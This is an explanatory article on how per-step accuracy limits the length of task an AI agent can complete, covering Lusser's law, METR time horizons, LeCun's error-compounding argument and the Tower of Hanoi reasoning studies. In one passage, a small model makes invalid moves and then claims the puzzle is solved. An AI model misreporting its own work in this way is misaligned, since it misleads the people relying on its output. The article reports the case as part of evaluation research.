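# Per-step accuracy and the length of task an AI model can complete

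## Steps, success rates and task length

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first became popular for answering one question at a time. Developers now also use them to build agents, software that lets a model take a series of actions, such as looking something up, running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A long task may take hundreds of these actions, and an error in any one of them can ruin the result. How often a model gets a single step right therefore affects how long a task it can finish. Researchers disagree about how much this relation explains and whether it is encouraging or discouraging for the technology.

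A model that makes mistakes half as often can get about twice as far through a task before making one. If two models score 99% and 99.5% on a test of short questions, few people would choose between them on that evidence, since a different set of questions might erase the half-point gap. But when each answer feeds into the next and one wrong answer ruins the whole task, the 99% model has an even chance of getting through about 69 questions, while the 99.5% model has the same chance of getting through about 138.

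### The basic measures

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the terms used in this subject. A *step* is one unit of work in a task, such as one lookup and addition, or one call to a tool like a search engine. *Step accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a model carries out a single step correctly, and the *step error rate* is 1 − p. Each step is judged separately from any earlier errors. If a model's running total is 37 when it should be 40, and the model then adds 5 and writes 42, that step counts as correct even though the total is still wrong.

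*Task accuracy*, a stricter measure, is the share of attempts in which the model completes a task of a given length without a mistake. The attempt with the wrong total therefore counts as a failure, and it would still count as one if the model noticed and corrected the mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Turning task accuracy into a length requires a *success threshold*, s, which is the success rate a model must reach for a task length to count as achieved, usually 50% or 80%. *Horizon length*, H, is the number of steps a model can complete at that threshold. (Sinha and colleagues define it as the first step at which task accuracy drops below the threshold, which is one step further on.) The 99% model above manages about 69 steps at a threshold of 50% but only about 22 at 80%. Someone who wants an agent to handle company accounts unsupervised will care more about the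 smaller number.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, uses "horizon" differently, to mean the number of decisions or actions that a task requires. Horizon in this sense is a property of the task, whereas horizon length in the sense above is a property of the model. The survey also distinguishes horizon from context length, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. For example, an agent may get through a very long task with a short context if its software keeps summarising what has happened so far.

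### Planning and execution

A model can fail at a long task because it does not know what to do, or because it knows but makes a mistake while doing it. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that books flights. A reasonable plan would be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts or reward programmes, and choose on cost and travel time. *Planning* means deciding on those steps and their order, and *execution* means carrying them out. In this example, the agent carries out each step by retrieving a piece of information and combining it with what it has already gathered.

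An agent that never thinks to check a traveller's baggage allowance has made a planning error, while one that checks it, reads 23 kilograms and records 32 has made an execution error. The two failures call for different remedies and support different conclusions about the model. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken execution errors for an inability to reason. If a model follows the right method for many steps of a long puzzle before going wrong, it evidently knew the method.

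Planning and execution are easiest to separate in the laboratory, where an experimenter can give the model a complete plan and score only the execution. In ordinary work there may be several good plans, and an agent that departs from the one it was given may still be doing the job correctly. The number of steps and their difficulty may also depend on the plan the agent chose. Execution is still the natural place to start because the arithmetic is simple.

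### The product rule

If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, then it gets two steps right in a row with probability p × p. Each further step multiplies the result by p again, so the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ.

If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing two steps without an error is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. That chance falls to about 60% over ten steps and 36% over twenty.

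| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The models have fairly similar success rates in the first column, but in the last column one finishes most of its tasks and another finishes essentially none. A step accuracy of 95% over 20 steps gives almost the same success rate as 99% over 100 steps. In both cases the model makes one mistake per run on average, and when step accuracy is this high, the average number of mistakes almost completely determines the chance of making none. Solving for the task length H at a fixed success rate gives a formula in which halving a small error rate roughly doubles H.

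The size of a step is a matter of choice. If every two steps of a 100-step task are counted as one, a model with 99% accuracy per step becomes a model with 98% accuracy over 50 steps, with the same 37% chance of finishing. A figure for step accuracy therefore means little without a definition of a step. Step accuracy also depends on more than the model. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, the software around a model that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed actions.

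### Lusser's law

Engineers used the same arithmetic long before anyone applied it to language models. They call it Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser, and apply it to machines that work only if every part works, with each part corresponding to a step.

Histories differ on the origin of Lusser's law. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed despite high-quality parts, and Lusser derived the law when the developers brought him in as a consultant. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, places the discovery in tests of the V-2 rocket. Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit the formula to both Lusser and his compatriot Eric Pieruschka.

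Before the product rule, Kopp writes, engineers used a "weak link" model, in which a system is about as reliable as its worst part. For a missile with fifty essential parts, each 99% reliable, that model gives a reliability of about 99%, while the product rule gives 60%. Carhart (1952) worked through this case in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* and found that with 300 such parts the chance of success would be only 5%. He also calculated how reliable the parts must be to keep the whole missile's failure rate to 5%. If the missile is treated as five large components, each can fail about 1% of the time, but if it is divided into fifty smaller ones, each can fail only 0.1% of the time.

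Carhart allowed that complicated missiles could work. By his count, only two of the first eighteen V-2s had worked, but after ten years of German rocket testing and some 62,000 changes during production, 75 or 80% of those fired at London and Antwerp performed reliably. The rocket had about 30,000 parts. If every part had been essential and the parts had failed independently, that record would have required a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per part. Carhart's main long-term remedy was better components.

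### What the rule assumes

Høyland and Rausand note that the law holds only under special assumptions. The *independent-step model*, which applies the product rule to an AI model working through a task, assumes that step accuracy is constant, that steps succeed or fail independently of one another, and that the AI model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make all three assumptions in their mathematical analysis, which they call illustrative, and drop them in their experiments.

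Constant accuracy means that steps don't get harder as the task goes on and that the model doesn't get worse at them. Real tasks mix easy and hard steps. If nineteen of a task's twenty steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average step accuracy is 97.5%. The product rule would then give a 60% chance of success, but the true chance is 50%. Multiplying the separate accuracies of the steps, if they are known, corrects this error. Declining accuracy over the course of a task is harder to correct for, because a short test won't show how far it falls.

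Independence means that success or failure at one step carries no information about the next. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from a software company's guide to reliability calculations, explains that if two parts in series always fail together from a shared cause, the pair is as reliable as one part alone, and so more reliable than the product rule implies. The same can happen with language models. Suppose a model attempts a twenty-step task a hundred times. In five attempts it misreads its instructions and gets every step wrong, and in the other ninety-five it gets every step right. Its step accuracy and task accuracy are both 95%, while the product rule would predict a task accuracy of 36%.

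Assuming no recovery means that any single mistake makes the whole task fail. Carhart thought this was roughly true of missiles, most of whose parts had no backup, and contrasted them with piloted aircraft, which have standby components and a copilot. He calculated that two guidance systems, each working 75% of the time, would together work 94% of the time if either could take over from the other. An agent that writes software can recover in a similar way, by running the program, seeing it crash and trying again. If a model with 95% step accuracy catches and repairs four out of five of its mistakes before they do harm, 99% of its steps end up correct, and its chance of finishing twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%. Carhart added that the device that switches to the backup must itself be reliable. Similarly, an agent has to notice its mistake and be able to undo it, which may not be possible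 if it has sent a payment to the wrong person.

So the independent compounding model can be wrong in either direction. Chen and colleagues call it "a useful null model", meaning a simple baseline to compare with what agents actually do, and they deny that experiments have confirmed it as a law. That seems right, because the model is useful for working out what would happen if steps were independent, like coin tosses, but showing that they are independent takes evidence.

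### Where opinions divide

A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) reaches *saturation* when the best AI models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. After that, it gives little information about whether newer models are still improving.

The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. Time horizon is measured in human time and horizon length in steps, and there is no fixed conversion between them, since an hour of expert work might take an agent ten steps or a thousand. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)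 write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability 0.95, a 20-step task succeeds with probability of about 0.36. Sinha and colleagues conclude that once step accuracy is high, small further gains let models complete much longer tasks, and that short tests understate this progress. In a 2023 slide deck, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued from similar assumptions that errors accumulate until a long enough task becomes hopeless. Others reject the independence assumption behind both arguments. If steps do not fail independently, step accuracy may be a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Another view is that the dispute over diminishing returns is partly about units, since the same series of models can show shrinking gains in percentage points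 and steady or growing gains in the length of task completed.

Which of these views is right depends on three questions of fact that arithmetic cannot settle. The first is whether accuracy per step stays steady over a long task or falls as work and mistakes accumulate. The second is whether high scores on short tests actually hide continuing progress or are merely compatible with it. The third is whether the rapid growth METR has measured in the length of tasks that agents complete came from more reliable steps, or whether agents became better at something else, such as planning or recovering from their own errors.

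## The case that small accuracy gains open up much longer tasks

In a September 2025 paper, presented at ICLR the following April, Sinha and colleagues asked whether building larger language models is still worthwhile. Gains on short tests had been shrinking, which seems to suggest that extra computing power brings less and less improvement. The researchers accept that the gains per step are shrinking, but argue that this doesn't mean progress is slowing, because a small gain in accuracy can be a large cut in errors.

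### From step accuracy to horizon length

By the product rule, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. At the horizon length H, that chance has fallen to the success threshold s, so

pᴴ = s

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the power into a multiplication, H × ln p = ln s. Dividing by ln p then gives the formula that Sinha and colleagues call Proposition 1:

H = ln s / ln p

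Because s and p are below 1, both logarithms are negative and H is positive. For a model with 99% step accuracy and a threshold of 50%, H is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The derivation doesn't depend on what the steps are, so, as Sinha and colleagues note, it applies to any long task, not only to carrying out a ready-made plan.

When errors are rare, ln p is very close to minus the error rate. The logarithm of 0.99, for example, is −0.01005, and the error rate is 0.01. Replacing one with the other gives a version for the 50% threshold that is easier to use:

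H ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A model that errs once in 100 steps makes its first mistake at step 100 on average. A few very long runs raise that average, and about half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69.

| Step accuracy | Errors | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
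| 99% | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Each extra nine of per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times longer. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens every horizon by a factor of about 3.1, and raising it from 50% to 99% shortens every horizon by a factor of about 69, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect how fast the horizon grows. But at a 99% threshold, a model that errs once in 10,000 steps has a horizon of only about 100 steps.

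### What half a point is worth

At the 50% threshold, an extra half point of step accuracy doubles the horizon of a model at 99%, but extends the horizon of a model at 80% only from 3.1 steps to 3.2. The gain removes half of the first model's errors but only one in forty of the second's. For a model at 99.4%, the same gain removes five in six errors and extends the horizon from 115 steps to 693.

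The slope of the horizon curve at the 50% threshold is ln 2 / (p × (ln p)²), where p is the per-step accuracy. For high accuracies, this is close to 0.69 / (1 − p)². Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts the error rate to a twentieth, so the curve becomes about 400 times as steep. The slope gives a good estimate only for gains that are small compared with the error rate. Extrapolating from the slope at 99% gives 35 extra steps for a half-point gain, but the actual increase is 69 because the curve steepens as accuracy rises.

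Sinha and colleagues point out that the horizon grows sharply beyond a step accuracy of 80%, which the leading models now reach on many question-answering tests. But the curve has no turning point at 80%. Where it seems to start rising steeply depends on how many steps the vertical axis covers. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% roughly doubles the horizon, and so does cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%. The second doubling is more striking because it takes an accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, and adds about 350 steps instead of three or four.

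### The accuracy needed to keep the horizon doubling

The formula also works in reverse, to find how step accuracy must rise if the horizon is to keep doubling. For a model to go twice as far as its predecessor, it has to get two steps right as often as the predecessor got one right. Its step accuracy must therefore be the square root of the old one. A model with 50% step accuracy has a horizon of exactly one step at the 50% threshold. If the horizon then doubles t times, it reaches 2^t steps, and the step accuracy is

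p(t) = 2^(−1/2^t)

| Doublings (t) | Horizon at 50% | Step accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 2 steps | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 91.7% | 7.6 |
| 4 | 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 |

(The gains are calculated from the unrounded accuracies.) Each gain is smaller than the last and approaches half the previous one. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that anyone who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that progress was slowing to a stop, even though the horizon doubled in every row.

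Sinha and colleagues connect this path with METR's measurements, in which the time horizon of the best models on software tasks doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which updates the method, again found a doubling time of 196 days when it kept the older estimates for the earliest models. At seven months per doubling, the six doublings in the table would take three and a half years, and each additional nine would take a little under two years. The comparison assumes that an hour of skilled human work contains about the same number of steps in short tasks as in long ones, so that doubling the hours also doubles the steps.

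Growth has lately been faster than that. In a January note on the limitations of the time horizon, METR (2026) put the increase over the previous nine months at about sixfold. If the independent-step model held, a sixfold increase would require the error rate to fall to a sixth. A model with 99% step accuracy would have to reach 99.83%, a change of less than one percentage point on a short test. Task length could therefore grow rapidly while scores on short tests barely change. The calculation does not show whether agents actually improved in this way.

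Shrinking gains alone also do not show that the horizon is doubling. Suppose successive models score 90%, 94%, 96%, 97% and 97.5%. Each gain is half the one before, much as in the last rows of the table, but these scores are approaching 98%, not 100%. The horizon rises from 7 steps to 27 and can never pass 34. For the horizon to keep doubling, the distance to a perfect score has to keep halving. With only a few test results, it may be hard to tell whether scores are approaching 100% or a lower ceiling.

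### Hyperbolic and exponential growth

In the body of the paper, Sinha and colleagues correctly say that the horizon grows "hyperbolically" with step accuracy. The abstract is easy to misread as claiming exponential growth, because it describes small gains in accuracy as compounding into "exponential improvements in the length of tasks".

The horizon is 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles each time the error rate halves. Starting from 98% accuracy, the first doubling takes a gain of one percentage point, the second half a point and the third a quarter. This growth is hyperbolic, and it has no upper limit as accuracy approaches 100%. If the growth were exponential, every doubling would take the same gain in accuracy, and the horizon would still be finite at 100%. Hyperbolic growth is therefore faster than exponential growth close to perfect accuracy.

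If step accuracy is fixed, the chance of finishing a task falls exponentially as the task gets longer. For the same reason, a given proportional improvement in step accuracy multiplies that chance by a factor that grows exponentially with task length. A 1% proportional improvement multiplies the chance of finishing a ten-step task by 1.1 and a hundred-step task by 2.7.

Growth over time is different again, because it depends on how quickly developers reduce errors. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if the error rate halves at regular intervals, and the formula gives no reason to expect that it will. Here are three invented histories of a model family, each with the same first year:

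| Error rate at the start and after 1, 2 and 3 years | Horizon at 50%, in steps | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% | 17, 34, 69, 138 | exponential |
| 4%, 2%, 1.33%, 1% | 17, 34, 52, 69 | linear |
| 4%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 17, 34, 34, 34 | none after the first year |

Proposition 1 holds in every row. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how models improve, including how much computing power each further cut in the error rate requires. The case for continued scaling therefore depends on empirical evidence that errors will keep falling, as well as on the formula.

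The argument by Sinha and colleagues requires step accuracy to be still rising, though perhaps by too little to show up on a short test. Some readers of the paper have overlooked this premise. Kellogg (2025), in a Bluesky thread summarizing the paper's lesson, wrote that single-step accuracy has "hit a wall", and has even regressed in some areas, while on long tasks "we're just getting started". If both remarks concern the same steps, they contradict the formula, in which the horizon stops growing when step accuracy stops rising and shrinks when it falls. Agents could also complete longer tasks without improving per step if they became better at repairing their mistakes, but that would be a different explanation from the one in Proposition 1.

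METR's own scores can cause a similar confusion, because they measure the share of whole tasks completed, not step accuracy. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay from December 2025, observed that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, and that METR's method turned this gap into roughly double the time horizon. Proposition 1 does not explain the doubling, because step accuracies of 70% and 75% would give horizons of 1.9 and 2.4 steps, an increase of only about a quarter. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a METR employee explained in the same discussion that their lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in the score correspond to repeated doublings in length. The doubling between these two models is therefore no evidence that errors compound from step to step.

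### From task length to economic value

Sinha and colleagues use the mathematics to argue that short tests can be a misleading guide to whether further investment in computing power is worthwhile. Employers often pay people for their time, and an agent's value may likewise depend on the length of task it can complete. If so, the diminishing returns per step that short tests show would be real, but the tests would understate the benefits that build up over a long task. On this view, task length may be a better measure of what a model is worth.

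The inference is strongest where customers pay only for finished work. Suppose a firm sells reports that each take an agent 100 steps, and it must discard any report with a mistake. With 99% step accuracy it can sell 37 of every 100 reports it attempts, and with 99.5% it can sell 61, which raises its income by about two thirds. For 500-step reports, the same half point would raise its income twelvefold, although most attempts would still fail. A firm selling answers to single questions would gain about half a per cent, so an investor who looked only at single questions would badly underrate the better model.

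Sinha and colleagues offer the mathematics only as an illustration, and they make the economic claim conditional. In *How to game the METR plot*, one of them, Goel, still considered task length a much more meaningful measure than accuracy, and pointed out that labour laws are also often written in hours of work. But he warned against basing investment decisions on METR's chart, because by his count only 14 of the tasks behind it were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were advancing. He did not dispute the link between task length and value.

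That link is the weakest part of the argument. It holds for the imaginary firm because a single mistake makes a report worthless, but many employers would have a person check the work and fix the mistakes. Over a 700-step job, a model with 99% step accuracy makes about seven mistakes and a model with 99.5% makes three or four. If each takes ten minutes to fix, the better model saves 35 minutes of human work. Halving the error rate again saves about 17 minutes, and the next halving about nine. Returns do diminish in this case, because the saving depends on the number of mistakes and not on how far the model gets before the first one. The value of a small gain in accuracy therefore depends on whether a mistake ruins the job or only adds to the time spent fixing it.

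Even the 35-minute saving may be an overestimate. METR cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more labour to fix. If the remaining mistakes in the 700-step job took twenty minutes each instead of ten, the better model would save nothing. According to the same note, finding the real saving would require measuring how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing parts of the work themselves.

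OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark from freelance software jobs with real prices. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on it. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, so models should fail more often on expensive jobs. The METR note doesn't explain why this correlation was absent. The result comes from one benchmark, and price may also reflect urgency or a client's budget. Still, if length was not what kept models from doing the better-paid jobs, the ability to complete longer tasks will not necessarily let them do those jobs.

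Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has asked why people went on writing their own emails when most emails take less than an hour to write and the best models could by then do roughly hour-long tasks half the time. It accepts that people underuse the technology, but looks mainly for explanations in what the systems can do. The success threshold may be part of the answer. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. Under the independent-step model, an agent with 99.9% step accuracy can complete a 693-step task half the time, but can manage only 20 steps at a 98% success rate. It could therefore look very capable on a chart of 50% horizons and still be of little use to an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time. If its error rate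 fell tenfold, to 0.01% per step, it could manage about 200 steps at the 98% threshold.

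## The case that accumulating errors keep long tasks out of reach

The product rule implies that an imperfect model's chance of finishing a task without a mistake falls towards zero as the task gets longer. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put this argument on a slide for a debate at New York University in March 2023.

### LeCun's slide

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Researchers call such models autoregressive. LeCun pictures all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If every token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

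P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the product rule, where each token is a step and 1 − e is the step accuracy. LeCun showed the slide again in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), and concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts about the original slide, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he accepted that training can reduce e but denied that it can remove the problem.

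Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if the chance of error per token is 0.1%, the chance that an answer is still correct falls to a half after about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of English. Chatbots often write several pages without a serious mistake, so either their error rate is much lower than 0.1% or the calculation leaves something out.

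Miranda points out that the formula needs all three assumptions of the independent-step model. LeCun has acknowledged one of them, independence, which he calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the slide he showed in September 2025 stated this assumption explicitly. The assumption that errors are fatal is harder to defend for tokens than for missile parts. A model can write a wrong number in its working and correct it a line later, so one wrong token doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong.

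Fridman asked whether the truths in a model's training data might pull it back towards correct answers. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, while the rest are too varied to cover. That may be right, but the argument is about unfamiliar questions rather than long answers, since a model could get an unfamiliar question wrong in its first sentence.

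In 2026 LeCun has put more weight on another objection. In the talk described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he regards language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He wants to replace them with systems built around a *world model*, which predicts what state the world will be in after a given action and so lets the system compare plans before acting. He made much the same case in May on the podcast episode Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he grants that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but thinks them useless for data such as video from industrial sensors. (He has left Meta and co-founded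 AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative, so he has a stake in the answer.)

This newer objection is mainly about planning, whereas the slide was about execution. An agent that cannot foresee the effect of deleting a file may decide to delete it and then do so without error, so the objection could be right even if token errors never compounded.

### How accurate reliable work has to be

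Under LeCun's formula, an agent needs higher accuracy per step when the work must be right nearly every time. Suppose a company wants an agent to complete a 1,000-step job without a mistake in 99% of attempts. Its accuracy per step must be the thousandth root of 0.99, or about 99.999%, which allows about one error in 100,000 steps.

| Length of task | Error rate allowed at 50% success | At 95% success | At 99% success |
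|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 19,500 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 10,000 steps | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 195,000 | 1 in 995,000 |

Checking that an agent meets such a standard also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it completes the 1,000-step job at least 99% of the time, the company would have to see about 300 runs in a row succeed. To be equally confident of a success rate above 50%, it would need only five.

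In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained mainly about reliability. METR's chart had shown a time horizon of about sixteen hours for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and some forecasters worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success threshold, and that a chart with such a low threshold does not address reliable performance at all. He acknowledged that METR also publishes an 80% version, which has the same general shape but much lower values. But he wrote that nobody has the data for 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

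Under the independent-step model, Marcus's objection would be too strong, because the time horizon at one success rate determines the horizon at every other. If human work contains a constant number of steps per hour, a 50% time horizon of sixteen hours implies a 99% horizon of about fourteen minutes. That would discourage anyone hoping to leave an agent unsupervised for a day, but the 99% horizon would double whenever the 50% horizon doubled. Marcus's objection is sound if real agents depart from the model, since their 99% horizon could then be longer or shorter than fourteen minutes and could grow at a different rate. Only measurements at the higher success rates would settle whether they do.

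Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking rather than from larger models. This matters for forecasting because these techniques probably work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. Agents might then become very reliable at long programming jobs but remain unreliable at jobs whose results are hard to check.

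### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. Under the product rule, a model needs 99.93% accuracy per move to have a 50% chance of finishing the ten-disc puzzle.

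In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to several models. They compared "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, with versions of the same models that do not. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was wrong.

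On small puzzles the ordinary versions did as well as the thinking versions or better. The thinking versions pulled ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight discs. (The result on medium-sized puzzles is awkward for LeCun's formula if n counts all the tokens a model writes, since the models that wrote more did better.)

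Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of discs. They found it odd that executing a known method was as hard as discovering one. They also noticed that thinking models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. They conclude that current models may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

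Sinha and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, counting the same failures as execution errors. They argue that the supplied algorithm didn't help because the models already knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues anticipated a version of this reply, that models have memorised the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, and repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers must swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm searches for a solution by trying possible moves and backing out of dead ends, which can take many more steps than the solution itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can execute a finished plan.

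Shojaee and colleagues agree with Sinha and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest, because they also describe part of the problem as a limitation in executing steps. But Shojaee and colleagues regard the ability to follow a procedure consistently as part of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues treat it as a separate skill that improves with scale.

### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the design of the experiment. A model attempting a large puzzle must list thousands of moves, and in one replication a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program to solve the fifteen-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though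 he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

He also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve discs. They pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only eleven moves.

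The output limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full solution of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and he concedes that most models collapsed well before reaching the limit. He suggests that they ended their answers early. But according to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move in an eight-disc puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50. Stopping early would leave out later moves, but it would not make an earlier move illegal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a test on puzzles of up to eight discs, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and also finds that token limits were not the main constraint.

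*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then tried to put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. It then listed about forty more invalid moves, and its answer ended at move 63 with the claim that the puzzle was solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

### What the product rule can explain

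The product rule can easily make the success rate look as if it collapses. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a modest increase in the size of the puzzle causes a large drop in the chance of success.

| Discs | Moves | Accuracy per move needed for 50% success | Success rate at 99.5% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.46% | 53% |
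| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% | practically 0 |

The model in the last column is the same at five discs as at twelve. The rule also explains why the first mistake usually comes early in a long solution, since the number of moves a model makes before its first mistake depends on its accuracy and not on the length of the puzzle.

However, the success rate fell more steeply than the product rule predicts. The thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. If that means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the rule predicts a success rate of about 71% with eight discs, but Shojaee and colleagues report almost none. Luck could account for part of the gap, since 25 attempts is a small sample, but even a true rate of 80% with five discs would predict 16% with eight. Accuracy per move was therefore probably lower in the larger puzzle.

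River Crossing is a clearer exception. The same Claude model could reliably make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but typically went wrong by the fourth of eleven moves in River Crossing. No single per-step accuracy fits both results. Lawsen argues that a Tower of Hanoi move takes hardly any thought, so a long solution to that puzzle can be easier than a short solution to a harder one. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few large River Crossing puzzles. Either explanation could be right, and both concern what determines p, which the product rule does not explain.

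The rule also doesn't account for a model that thinks less as the puzzle gets harder. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests one possible explanation, that the model predicts its answer will be too long to fit and stops early. This is a guess about the model's internal process, but if it is right, the resulting failures don't come from accumulated errors.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choice caused the mistakes. They set DeepSeek-R1's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that it always picked the most probable token. The model then never solved the eight-disc puzzle, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with randomness. This is weak evidence that the mistakes were not only due to chance. There is only one standard eight-disc puzzle, and a model without randomness should answer it the same way every time, so repeating the attempt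 adds almost nothing.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

LeCun and Sinha et al. use the same equation but hold different parts of it fixed. LeCun assumes a constant error rate, so the chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. Sinha et al. calculate how long a task can be at a fixed success rate, and that length grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Both results are correct as algebra. A real job has a definite length, so whether a model can complete it depends on how low the error rate can go.

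They therefore disagree about whether p can keep rising. Marcus compares extending METR's curve indefinitely to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and expecting it to keep doubling until college. Progress could stall in the same way, particularly if each further nine of reliability is harder to achieve than the last, but the analogy gives no reason to expect a stall at any particular error rate.

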